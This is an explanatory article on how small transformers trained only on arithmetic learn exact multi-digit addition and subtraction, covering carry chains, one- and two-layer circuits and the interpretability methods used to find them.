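# How small transformers trained only on arithmetic learn to add and multiply exactly

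## What does a transformer have to compute to add two numbers?

The transformer is the neural-network design behind today's large language models. Those models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, but researchers have also trained much smaller transformers from scratch, starting from random weights and using only sums or products as training data. Some of these small models make almost no mistakes. They are useful for studying how neural networks work internally because people can write down a correct procedure for addition and check a proposed explanation against it, which they can't do for most tasks. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) chose addition and subtraction as a testbed for this reason in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, but warned that a trained network may implement a valid procedure other than the one a person would write.

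### Columns and carries

School addition works through the decimal places, or columns, from the units upward. Number the units column 0, call the two digits in column k aₖ and bₖ, and call the carry that arrives there cₖ. The column total is aₖ + bₖ + cₖ. The answer digit is this total mod 10, meaning the remainder after division by 10, and the carry into the next column is 1 if the total reaches 10 and 0 otherwise. Nothing arrives in column 0. A total never exceeds 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so when adding two numbers the carry is never more than 1 (in multiplication it often is). For 368 + 274 = 642 the work looks like this:

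| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 8 + 4 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 (tens) | 6 + 7 | 1 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 3 + 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

A column's two digits usually determine whether it sends a carry to the next column. A pair that sums to 10 or more, such as 8 + 4 or 6 + 7, always produces a carry. A pair that sums to 8 or less, such as 3 + 2, never does, because an incoming carry raises the sum to 9 at most. A pair that sums to exactly 9, such as 5 + 4, produces a carry only if it receives one. Quirke and colleagues label these three cases 1, 0 and U, for "uncertain". Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 10 or more, 45 to 8 or less, and only 10 to exactly 9.

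The ten digit pairs that sum to 9 cause most of the difficulty. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the units column totals 13 and sends a carry. The tens and hundreds digits each sum to 9, so the carry passes through both columns, forming a carry chain, and becomes the leading 1. Changing only the last digit of 448, from 8 to 4, changes every digit of the answer, which becomes 0999.

The carry into a column depends on the nearest column to its right whose two digits don't sum to 9. If those digits sum to 10 or more, the carry is 1. If they sum to 8 or less, or if there is no such column, the carry is 0.

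### The task as a transformer receives it

The models here are decoder-only transformers, which read a sequence of tokens from left to right and extend it. In this work each digit or symbol is usually one token, so "368+274=" is eight tokens long. Quirke and colleagues use a vocabulary of only the ten digits and the symbols +, −, =, * and /.

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. Each position then has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so after any layer, the stream at a position equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added there.

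A layer has two parts, and they do different work:

- Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at the "=" position gives a weight to that position and to each earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds the weighted mixture of what it reads there to the stream at "=". No position can draw on later ones.
- The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works within a single position. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (for instance one that sets negative values to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix.

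Quirke and Barez (2023) stress in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* that only attention heads can move information between positions. The two digits of a column are several tokens apart, so heads have to bring them together at one position. An MLP can then compute something that depends on the pair, such as its sum mod 10 or which of the three cases it falls under.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and outputs the token with the highest score. Each run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. The model appends that token to the sequence and runs again to produce the next one.

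### Why the first answer digit is the hard one

A model that writes its answer in ordinary notation must produce the highest digit first, which, as Quirke and Barez point out, rules out the schoolbook method of starting with the units. For 555 + 448, the forward pass at "=" must output the leading 1, which depends on the carry from 5 + 8 in the units. The tens and hundreds each sum to 9, so they carry only if they receive a carry. The model can classify both columns while it is still reading the second number, but it can't determine the leading digit until it reads the final 8, just one token before "=".

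Once the model has written the top answer digit in a chain of columns that each sum to 9, the remaining digits take less work. The model can work out the carry into a column from that column's answer digit and its two question digits. If the next column down sums to 9, the carry into that column must be the same. The model therefore has to work through the whole chain for only one digit, either the one just above the chain or the one at its top. Writing the answer in reverse, with the units digit first, avoids most of the problem because each carry then depends only on columns the model has already answered.

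A second constraint comes from depth. Suppose a model imitated the schoolbook method inside one forward pass: layer 1 settles the carry out of the units, layer 2 uses it to settle the carry out of the tens, and so on. A layer can only use what earlier layers have produced, at its own position or at earlier ones. A longer input offers more positions but no more consecutive steps. On this plan a two-layer model could push a carry through about two columns, and the number of layers stays fixed while the numbers can be of any length. (Writing out intermediate steps gets around this, since every written token brings a new forward pass.)

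But the limit applies only to adding column by column. The carry into a column is 1 exactly when some lower column sums to 10 or more and every column in between sums to 9. There is one such condition for each lower column, and they can all be checked at once. This is why addition is in the complexity class AC⁰, which means that circuits of a fixed depth, built from simple logic gates, can add numbers of any length if the circuits may grow wider. According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), the construction carries over to an idealised transformer whose heads each pick out a single position, so a transformer can in principle produce every digit of a sum without writing out intermediate steps.

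Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Quirke and colleagues found that one layer was too few for long carry chains, but two were enough for sums of up to 13 digits. Two layers cannot process 13 columns one at a time, so those models must use another method.

### What "exact" can mean

The strongest claim that a small transformer adds "exactly" is that it gives the right answer for numbers of any length. Testing alone can't establish this, because there is always a longer number to try. Proving it takes an argument based on the model's weights, and the position encodings (which tell the transformer where each token stands) must still work beyond the lengths seen in training.

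A weaker claim is that the model is correct on every input of one given length. There are a million pairs of three-digit numbers, and a computer can test them all. There are 10 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and each further digit multiplies the count by 100.

Most published results make only the weakest claim, that testing found few or no errors. The usual measure is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. Quirke and colleagues tested each of their models on a million questions, and several five-digit adders got none wrong. They also report that, at the 95% confidence level, zero errors in a million questions are compatible with an error rate of up to 3.69 per million. At that upper limit, a model would get about 36,900 of the 10 billion possible five-digit questions wrong.

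Random tests also rarely include the longest carry chains. For a carry to start in the units and run through every other column of a five-digit sum, the units pair must sum to 10 or more (45 chances in 100) and each of the other four pairs to exactly 9 (1 chance in 10 each). That happens 45 times in a million, and for ten-digit numbers less than once in a billion. A model that got every one of these ten-digit sums wrong, but all others right, would almost certainly get a perfect score on a million random questions.

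### Looking inside

Since testing leaves such gaps, it helps to find out how a model arrives at its answers. Researchers look for a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a part of the network's computation whose components jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. In a model that adds, the components are mostly attention heads and MLP layers, and researchers use a few standard methods to identify them.

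To ablate a component, an experimenter replaces its output with an uninformative value, such as zero or the component's average output over many inputs, and checks what the model can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. If carries go wrong when a head is removed, they depended on that head, though the experiment does not show what the head computes. It is harder to interpret a removal that changes nothing, because the head may still contribute to the intact model if a backup can take over when it is gone. Quirke and colleagues found this problem in models that both add and subtract, where ablating components one at a time had missed some heads that mattered only as a group.

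Activation patching is a more targeted method that copies an internal state from the model's run on one input into its run on another. For example, the four-digit answer to 555 + 444 begins with 0, and the answer to 555 + 448 begins with 1. If copying one head's output from the second run into the first changes the leading 0 to a 1, then that output contains the information about the carry that determines the leading digit. As a control, the same head's output can be swapped between the runs on 555 + 447 and 555 + 448. Both sums carry out of the units, so the swap should not change the leading digit.

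Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the direction of copying matters. Copying a state from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. A state can pass one test and fail the other, and either result holds only for the kinds of input tested. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of metric and the way the input is corrupted can also change the result.

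A linear probe is a separate, simple predictor trained to read some quantity off a model's internal state. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the total of each column, carry included, could be read from the internal state of a transformer that multiplies. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, since it may be left over from earlier processing, as Barez and colleagues note. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls a failed probe poor evidence that the information is absent.

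### Modular addition is a different problem

In a well-known analysis of addition, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute a + b mod 113. Each number from 0 to 112 is a single token, as is the answer, so there are no columns to carry between. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so the researchers could test the model on every pair they had held out of training.

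The network they took apart treats numbers as angles. Picture a clock face with 113 marks: to add b to a, start at mark a and turn by b marks, and going past the top takes care of the "mod 113". In the network, the embedding holds the sine and cosine of wa and wb, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. The attention and MLP layers combine them through the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

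and its counterpart for the sine. The output stage then gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder. A single clock would separate the candidates badly, because the runner-up's score is about 99.8% of the winner's. The network therefore uses five values of w at once, and their waves reinforce each other only at the right answer. Mathematicians call a description in terms of such waves a Fourier representation, hence the name Fourier code. When the researchers ablated the five key frequencies, performance fell to chance. Ablating the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

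Networks trained on this task can learn different solutions. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained a much simplified transformer whose number vectors sometimes formed circles and sometimes grids. The circles gave better accuracy on unseen pairs.

A Fourier code can also represent the ten digits. Bai and colleagues found that their multiplying transformer represents the digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits the other, with each digit d opposite d + 5. Waves that repeat every five digits determine a digit's position around its pentagon, and a signal that alternates between even and odd digits determines which pentagon it is on.

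Turning around a clock with ten marks gives the digit to write in each column of a sum, because that digit is the column's total mod 10, but it doesn't give the carry. For example, 8 + 4 and 1 + 1 both end at 2, but only 8 + 4 carries a 1 to the next column. A network that adds multi-digit numbers therefore has to compute its carries from something other than the position on the clock.

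## What does a one-layer transformer learn about addition?

A one-layer transformer has only one round of attention and one MLP to compute a digit and any carry into it. Quirke and Barez (ICLR 2024) trained such a model on five-digit addition and worked out most of the method it learned. Their model, which has three attention heads, reads a question such as 54321+77779= and writes a six-digit answer, here 132100, starting with the highest digit. If the sum is below 100,000, the answer starts with a 0.

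The model saw 1.8 million training questions according to the paper's main text, or about 1.5 million according to its appendix. Either figure is less than 0.02% of the 10 billion possible questions, so memorised answers can't explain the low error on new ones. Quirke and Barez also added questions with long carry chains to the training data.

### Five subtasks

Nanda and colleagues noticed that when a one-layer transformer learns five-digit addition, the error on each answer digit drops at a different time, and the order of these drops varies between training runs. Before running any experiments, Quirke (2023) proposed in a hackathon report, *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, that this happens because the model learns a few small subtasks separately, column by column. Quirke and Barez kept these subtasks but changed their names slightly.

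| Subtask | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base Add | Adds a column's two digits mod 10, ignoring any carry | 8 + 4 gives 2 |
| Make Carry | Checks whether the two digits sum to 10 or more | 8 + 4: yes |
| Make Sum 9 | Checks whether the two digits sum to exactly 9 | 5 + 4: yes |
| Use Carry | Adds 1 to a column if the digits of the next lower column sum to 10 or more | the tens in 18 + 14 |
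| Use Sum 9 | Passes a carry on through a column whose digits sum to 9 | the tens in 45 + 55 |

Base Add, Make Carry and Make Sum 9 each need only the two digits of one column. Use Carry and Use Sum 9 combine results from several columns, so they don't help until the simpler subtasks work.

Quirke expected Base Add alone to get a digit right 50% of the time, Use Carry to add 45 percentage points, and Use Sum 9 to add the last 5. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 always produce a carry. Another 10 sum to 9 and produce a carry only if they receive one, which happens about half the time. In the remaining 50% of cases, no carry reaches the next digit, so Base Add is enough. The model should therefore learn Base Add first, because it brings the largest gain and depends on nothing else, and Use Sum 9 last.

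### How the model predicts one digit

The hundreds digit of 54321 + 77779 shows the whole method at work. The model has already written 1, 3 and 2. In the forward pass that produces the next digit, each of the three heads attends to the two digits of a different column:

- The digit-sum head attends to the hundreds digits, 3 and 7, and does Base Add. They sum to 10, so the result is 0. This head's output can take ten values.
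- The next-column head attends to the tens digits, 2 and 7. Its output distinguishes three cases: the pair sums to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less. Here the sum is 9.
- The two-down head attends to the units digits, 1 and 9. Its output distinguishes only two cases, a carry or no carry. Here the pair sums to 10, so there is a carry.

The MLP then combines the three results. It adds 1 to the digit sum if the next lower column sums to 10 or more, or if that column sums to 9 and the two-down head detects a carry. Otherwise it adds nothing. In the example, the tens sum to 9 and the units carry, so the MLP gives the correct digit, 0 + 1 = 1.

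The same rule can be written as a formula. Let Mₖ be 1 if the digits of column k sum to 10 or more and 0 otherwise, and let Nₖ be 1 if they sum to exactly 9 and 0 otherwise. Then the model's answer digit in column k is

(aₖ + bₖ + Mₖ₋₁ + Nₖ₋₁ × Mₖ₋₂) mod 10

The three heads can pass the MLP 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 different combinations. Quirke and Barez think the MLP works as a lookup table that has learned the right answer digit for each one. They say they haven't proven this by experiment, but argue that the MLP is large enough to hold 60 entries without interference. Their evidence would fit equally well with an MLP that computed the same digits in some other way.

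The tens and units digits need only part of the rule, since there are fewer columns below them. The top two answer digits are less well understood. The model learns them faster and reaches a lower loss on them, and at "=" it uses all three heads even where the rule doesn't require all three. Quirke and Barez assume the model has a better procedure for these digits but don't identify it.

### The evidence for this account

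Some of the evidence comes from watching the model learn. Quirke and Barez plotted the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, separately for each answer digit. The six curves fall largely independently of one another. The leading digit improves fastest, which makes sense because it can only be 0 or 1. For the middle columns, they also separated questions that need only Base Add from those that need Use Carry. Both curves start high and drop quickly, but the Base Add curve drops first, as expected from the list of subtasks. The curve for Use Sum 9 questions stays much noisier than the others.

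The attention patterns show which digits each head reads, but not what it computes from them. From "=" onward, every head moves one column to the right each time the model writes a token, and the three heads stay one column apart. For example, the two-down head reads the tens digits first, then the next-column head reads them, and finally the digit-sum head reads them when the model is about to write the answer's tens digit. On a plot, this looks like two staircases, one through each number in the question. Quirke and Barez found the same staircases in models trained on 10-digit and 15-digit addition.

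To test that, Quirke and Barez ablated one head at a time and measured the effect on questions that need only Base Add. Removing the digit-sum head raised the average loss from 0.05 to 3.7 (4.7 in an appendix table), while removing either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct digit, so 0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 95%. Guessing evenly among ten digits would give a loss of 2.3, so the model without its digit-sum head did worse than guessing.

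This is strong evidence about the digit-sum head but weak evidence about the other two, because a head that handles carries should matter little on questions without carries. Quirke and Barez do report that removing the next-column head did more damage than removing the two-down head, which fits how often each should affect an answer. They also trained a second one-layer model with a different random seed, a different training algorithm and a "+" sign at the start of each answer. They searched that model automatically, combining ablation with checks on the kinds of question affected, and found components that do Base Add and components that handle carries, though some components remained unidentified. The second model had the same strengths and weaknesses as the first.

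A one-layer model has to calculate every answer digit afresh from the raw digits, because its only attention layer reads the token embeddings and no later layer can fetch a result computed at an earlier position. In another ablation by Quirke and Barez, removing the model's internal state at any of the eleven positions before "=" had almost no effect on the answer, and removing it at one of the next six positions mostly damaged a single answer digit. They conclude that the model puts off all calculation until it has read the whole question, and they suggest that such a compact method may be easier to learn. The ablation is less informative than it looks, since a one-layer model has no alternative.

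Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, independently found a similar attention pattern in one-layer, two-head encoder models trained on three-digit addition. Each position in these models can read the positions before and after it, and the models produce all the answer digits at once. Partway through training, the attention suddenly formed a staircase pattern linking digits in the same column, and accuracy jumped. The one-layer models never became perfect, but two-layer models trained on the same task did. Since these models don't have to write the highest digit first, that requirement can't be the only obstacle for a single layer. Kruthoff did not fully analyze the one-layer models, so it is unknown whether they fail for the same reason as Quirke and Barez's.

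### Where the circuit fails

The formula reaches only two columns down. It handles 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry from the units passes through one column that sums to 9, but fails on 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry passes through two. The leading 1 in 1000 depends on three facts: the hundreds sum to 9, the tens sum to 9, and the units carry. The heads supply at most the first two, since none of them attends to the units at that point. The two-down head outputs "no carry" whether the tens sum to 9 or to 3, so the MLP adds nothing and the leading digit comes out as 0.

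The sum 555 + 446 = 1001 contains the same kind of chain. A model that used only digit sums and direct carries would answer 0901. The tens receive the carry from the units, but the hundreds don't receive one because the tens digits sum to only 9. The formula above can carry past one 9, so it also gets the hundreds right and gives 0001. Both answers are missing the leading 1, and they are too small by 100 and 1000 respectively.

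This flaw barely lowers overall accuracy. The formula goes wrong whenever a column sums to 10 or more and the two columns immediately to its left each sum to 9. In a five-digit question this pattern can start in the units, tens or hundreds, each time with probability 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, so it appears in 1.35% of random questions. A model that followed the formula exactly would fail on all of these questions but still be right 98.65% of the time. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) tested a one-layer model on a million questions in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*. It got 12,621 wrong, slightly fewer than the 13,500 that the formula predicts. The better procedure that Quirke and Barez suspect for the top two digits could explain the difference.

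Average loss can be just as misleading. At the end of training, Quirke and Barez recorded a loss below 0.001 on Use Sum 9 questions, lower than on questions without carries. They warn that these averages are not very informative, because some question types were much more common in the training data than others. They saw the failure only when they separated the short chains from the long ones.

### Attempts to fix it with one layer

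Quirke and colleagues tried several changes that kept the model at one layer, and none of them lowered the loss:

- More questions with long carry chains in the training data made training faster but no more successful.
- Raising the number of heads from three to four or five did not help. An extra head could in principle attend to one more column, but in the four-head model of the earlier study, two heads had the same attention pattern. Quirke and Barez took this to mean that they were sharing one subtask.
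- Replacing "=" with the word "equals" gave the model several more tokens, and so more forward passes, between the end of the question and the first answer digit.

The extra tokens couldn't have helped a one-layer model in the way intended. Later positions can't use what the model computes while processing the word "equals", for the same reason that they can't use calculations done while reading the question.

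More heads and more hard examples could have helped, but training provides little incentive to learn longer chains. Reaching one column further would triple the number of combinations for the MLP, from 60 to 180, to correct an error that affects about one answer digit in 200. Quirke and Barez assume that such a small model lacks the capacity for both tasks, and that training favors Use Carry because carries from the next column are far more common. The experiments show that training didn't produce a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers correctly under the conditions tested, but they don't prove that it's impossible.

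Adding a second layer was not enough by itself either. The loss stayed high with two heads per layer, and the smallest model Quirke and colleagues found that reduced it substantially had two layers with three heads each.

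## How do deeper models resolve long carry chains?

In a one-layer transformer, attention heads can read only the raw digits, so the circuit that Quirke and Barez found can follow a carry through only one column that sums to 9. Heads in a second layer can also read what the first layer computed at other positions. The first layer can therefore classify each column, and the second can gather several of these classifications in one step.

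In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) worked out a procedure of this kind from a two-layer model that adds five-digit numbers. They later expanded the paper and renamed it *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. The 2026 revision covers 46 models.

### A label for every column

The procedure first gives each column k a label, STₖ, which is 1 if its two digits sum to 10 or more, 0 if they sum to 8 or less, and U if they sum to 9. The units column never receives a carry, so its label is 0 if its digits sum to 9.

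A rule called TriAdd combines the label of one column with the result for the columns below it. TriAdd(x, y) equals x if x is 0 or 1, and y if x is U. Applying the rule repeatedly turns every U into a definite answer. That answer is the resolved carry, SVₖ, which is the carry that column k really sends to the next column:

SV₀ = ST₀, and SVₖ = TriAdd(STₖ, SVₖ₋₁)

The answer digit in column k is the column's Base Add result (its two digits added mod 10) plus SVₖ₋₁, again mod 10. For 555 + 448 the calculation is:

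| Column | Digits | Base Add | ST | SV | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 5 + 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 (tens) | 5 + 4 | 9 | U | TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 | (9 + 1) mod 10 = 0 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 5 + 4 | 9 | U | TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 | (9 + 1) mod 10 = 0 |
| 3 (thousands) | none | – | – | – | SV₂ = 1 |

The result is 1003. For 555 + 444, all three columns sum to 9, but the units label is 0, so every carry resolves to 0 and the answer is 0999.

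The table runs from right to left, while the model reads 448 from left to right and has to write the leading 1 first. This is possible because TriAdd gives the same result whichever neighbouring columns it combines first. TriAdd(TriAdd(x, y), z) and TriAdd(x, TriAdd(y, z)) both return the first label from the left that isn't U, if there is one. A left-to-right procedure can record U for the hundreds, then U for the hundreds and tens together, and get 1 when it reaches the final 8.

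### Where the calculation takes place

For one five-digit model, Quirke and colleagues assigned each step to a node, by which they mean one attention head or one MLP layer working at one token position. In 55555 + 44448 = 100003, a carry from the units passes through four columns that each sum to 9. According to their map, the model handles it like this:

1. At the second number's hundreds digit, it labels the hundreds column U.
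2. At the tens digit, it labels the tens column U.
3. At the units digit, it combines the tens and units labels into a carry of 1.
4. At "=", it labels the two highest columns, combines everything and outputs the leading 1.
5. At each later position it adds one column's digits mod 10, adds the carry from below, and outputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and finally 3.

Ablation supports the part of this map that assigns the carry out of the tens and units to a first-layer head. This carry can affect the answer's hundreds digit and every digit above it, but not the two lowest digits. When Quirke and colleagues ablated the head, they found that exactly those higher digits depended on it.

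Quirke and colleagues settled on this map after two other hypotheses failed in testing. They also wrote the procedure as a Python program, which added a million pairs of numbers without an error. This confirms that the procedure is correct, but not that the model follows it.

One step of the map can't be literally right. In it, a first-layer head at "=" combines the labels of the thousands and hundreds with the carry worked out one token earlier, but a first-layer head can't read that earlier result. Either the head works from the raw digits again, or the second layer combines them. Linear probes in the 2026 revision point to the second layer. In models with five to eight digits, the resolved carry became readable only when the model was about to write the answer, two tokens late in the five- and six-digit models and three tokens late in the eight-digit model.

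A single late step can resolve a chain of any length if higher columns have more weight than lower ones. Suppose a column labelled 1 contributes +1, a column labelled 0 contributes −1, and U contributes nothing, and that each column has twice the weight of the one below. For 555 + 448, the weighted contributions from left to right are 0, 0 and +1, so the total is positive and there is a carry. For 355 + 448, they are −4, 0 and +1, so the total is −3 and there is no carry. The highest column labelled 1 or 0 outweighs all the columns below it combined, so the sign of the total determines whether there is a carry. Attention heads compute weighted sums, and an MLP can apply the threshold.

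Quirke and colleagues found indirect signs of such a scheme. When they gradually moved the carry input to the last layer's MLP from its "no carry" state to its "carry" state, the output switched abruptly from one digit to the other. This happened in addition models of five different sizes. In the models with 10 to 13 digits, the internal states for "carry" and "no carry" also lay closer together, as expected if the lowest columns get very small weights. If the weights doubled from each column to the next, the top column of a 13-digit sum would have 4,096 times the weight of the units. They claim only that this finding is consistent with a place-value code, and they did not show that the weights double.

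Activation patching showed that the five-digit model checks the tens digits again when it writes the hundreds digit, even though it has already worked out the carry at the end of the question. It relies on the earlier result only when the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues think the model learned this direct check early in training, when it was enough for about 90% accuracy, and added the correction for carry chains later.

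### How many models learned to do it

The 46 models mostly have two or three layers, with three or four heads in each. Quirke and colleagues generated new training questions at every step and altered 60% of them to make rare cases common. For addition, they changed some digits of one number so that those columns summed to 9. They introduced this change because an early model failed on long chains. Training one-layer models on more such questions had not fixed them, so the training data alone can't explain why the deeper models succeeded.

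They tested each model on a million questions. A model counts as accurate here if it made fewer than ten errors per million on every operation it was trained for:

| Trained on | Models | Accurate | Longest numbers handled accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 16 | 13 | 13 digits |
| Subtraction only | 7 | 2 | 8 digits |
| Both | 23 | 14 | 10 digits |

Three addition models missed this standard. One has a single layer and reproduces the earlier circuit. The other two have the usual two layers and three heads. The one that adds 14-digit numbers made 199 errors per million, while the one that adds 15-digit numbers made 10, perhaps because it trained for longer. These two results therefore don't establish 13 digits as the limit for a model of this shape.

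### Testing the explanation

Evidence for the three labels comes partly from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. When Quirke and colleagues applied it to the outputs of the heads that should compute ST, the questions fell into three clusters, one for each label.

To check whether later parts of the network use this distinction, Quirke and colleagues applied activation patching to four models: six- and eight-digit adders, and six- and eight-digit models that add and subtract. They copied the state that should hold the deciding carry from the run on one question into that of another. This flipped the digit that depended on the carry and left the other digits unchanged. As a control, they copied the state from questions with different digits but the same deciding carry.

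They also tested whether the nodes on their map were enough to do the addition. The five-digit adder has 152 nodes, and the map contains 48 of them. When they destroyed the outputs of the other 104, the model kept 0.94 of its accuracy. When they left a random set of 48 nodes intact instead, it kept 0.00. Under resample ablation, which replaces a node's output with one it produced on a different question, the model kept only 0.62 with the 48 mapped nodes intact. Misleading input from the other nodes therefore did much more harm than removing their information, so the circuit isn't fully isolated from the rest of the network.

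These experiments show that a resolved carry reaches the last layer's MLP and changes the answer, but not that any single head picks out the column that decides the carry. In the longest models, the probes couldn't establish where the carry comes from. Outside the four models, the evidence is mainly ablations and an automated search for nodes that attend to the right digits and affect the right answers. The maps become less detailed as the models get larger.

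### What the accurate models have in common

In every accurate model, the search found nodes that compute the Base Add result for each column, nodes that compute the labels, and a last layer that combines them. In the models that add, nodes at positions before "=" often contribute to several answer digits, while each position after it contributes to only one. The one-layer adder, by contrast, starts calculating only once it has the whole question.

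How the models arrange these parts varies widely:

- **Heads.** The same step can fall to different heads in different models. In one six-digit model, two heads share the Base Add step for every column.
- **Order.** That model doesn't label the columns from left to right. It labels the tens and hundreds first and the two highest columns last, just before it writes the first answer digit.
- **Redundancy.** Some models also compute the plain carry of the one-layer circuit, although the labels make it unnecessary. In longer models, removing a whole group of nodes with the same job does increasingly more damage than removing any one of them.

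Training length alone can change the number of nodes a model uses. Two five-digit adders started from the same random seed and made no errors in testing, but one used attention heads at 30 places, and the other, which trained more than twice as long, used them at 22.

### Subtraction uses the same idea

Borrows in subtraction work like carries in addition. A column must borrow if its upper digit is smaller than its lower digit, and doesn't borrow if the upper digit is larger. If the two digits are equal, the column borrows only when the column to its right does. In 6441 − 2443 = 3998, the units borrow because 1 is less than 3. The tens and hundreds both have 4 − 4, so the borrow passes through them to the thousands. The labels 1, 0 and U and the TriAdd rule work exactly as they do in addition.

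In subtraction, the models write the sign of the answer first, and if it is negative, the digits that follow must come from subtracting the first number from the second. The sign depends on whether the highest column has to borrow, which may again depend on the units column. Some of the models also guess the sign from the first digit of the question, treating an 8 or 9 as evidence for a positive answer. Later calculations have to correct this guess when it is wrong.

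Subtraction alone was harder to learn. Five of the seven subtraction-only models made between 487 and 6,672 errors per million. Their accuracy depended heavily on the random starting weights. Two six-digit models differed only in their seed, but one made 2 errors per million and the other made 3,889. The addition models were much less sensitive to the seed.

To test whether addition and subtraction can share a circuit, Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of a trained adder into a new, usually larger model and trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. One such model used 96 nodes, 48 of them from the adder. Of those 48, 42 still helped with addition, 40 helped with subtractions with a positive answer, and 29 helped with subtractions with a negative answer. A node that had computed only the Base Add result typically learned to compute the two kinds of difference as well. Models that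 learned both operations from random weights also shared nodes between them, so the copying didn't cause the overlap. Keeping the copied part unchanged was counterproductive. When the researchers reset one model's copied heads and MLPs to the adder's weights every 100 steps, it made 3,120 subtraction errors per million.

If a node computes a sum and two differences, the model has to select the right one. Replacing the whole internal state just before the last MLP turned a subtraction digit into the correct addition digit in 96% of cases. No single direction in that state had the same effect, so the choice of operation doesn't depend on one direction alone. The borrow is easier to locate. The model represents it along nearly the same direction in both kinds of subtraction, and represents the carry in addition along a different one. Quirke and colleagues made these measurements on one model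 with one seed.

When Quirke and colleagues kept only the nodes on their map, the models that both add and subtract always produced the right sign but got certain subtraction digits wrong. The map lacked the heads that matter only as a group, which were second- or third-layer heads that bring the borrow to the answer. Restoring about ten of these nodes brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 0.94, whereas restoring random nodes had little effect until about 80 were restored. Three heads share the work of bringing the borrow to the answer in the six-digit model, but a single head does most of it in the eight-digit model.

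### Kruthoff's division of labour

Kruthoff also analyzed the two-layer models that, unlike the one-layer ones, learned three-digit addition perfectly. These models have two heads per layer. He trained six of them, with different starting weights, on 30% of the 500,500 possible questions with sums below 1000 and tested them on the rest.

Kruthoff divides the work into four steps. The first layer adds the two digits of each column and determines whether they reach 10. After this layer, the internal states form separate groups for sums of 10 or more, sums of 8 or less, and sums of exactly 9, the same three cases as the labels 1, 0 and U. In the second layer, a "decision head" uses information from lower columns to determine whether a carry is due. The last MLP then adds the 1.

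To test the last two steps, Kruthoff ablated each component and checked whether the wrong digits were off by exactly one. The averages over six runs were:

| Component removed | Tens and hundreds in sums without carries | Tens and hundreds that are due a carry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision head | 31% and 52% right, the rest 1 too high | all right |
| Last MLP | 95% and 90% right, the rest 1 too low or too high | 0–14% right, nearly all the rest 1 too low |

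Without the decision head, the model still adds every carry that is due but also adds many that aren't, so the head prevents false carries. These results are averages, and individual runs differ widely. Without the last MLP, the model adds the digits of each column but leaves out the carry. Kruthoff could also disable only carrying by removing about 86 of the MLP's 128 neurons, which is too many to be a small specialised part of the layer.

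The internal states also show how a model can combine a carry with a clock-like representation of digits. In one model, the states for the tens digit form a pentagon, with digits five apart (0 and 5, 1 and 6, and so on) sharing a corner. When the tens column receives a carry, the arrangement turns by one corner. A separate direction in the state indicates whether this has happened, which can't be determined from the position on the pentagon.

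Three-digit sums are a weak test of long carry chains. Since the total stays below 1000, a carry can pass through at most one column that sums to 9, and even the one-layer circuit's formula covers that case. Kruthoff also trained a two-layer model on four-digit sums, where a carry can pass through two such columns. This model also made no errors, and removing its last MLP made every digit that should have received a carry exactly 1 too low.

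*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found a similar split between layers in a much smaller experiment, with four-layer models that add two-digit numbers. In the model trained to use as few attention connections as possible, the first layer attends to the digits of each column and the second attends to the carry only when it is needed. An ordinary model solved the same sums correctly with attention spread widely over the question, so the split may be partly due to the pressure for sparse attention.

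### Can both accounts be right?

Kruthoff agrees with Quirke and colleagues on the main points. The first layer distinguishes columns that carry, columns that don't, and columns that sum to 9. The second layer combines information from several columns, and the last MLP produces a digit that includes the carry.

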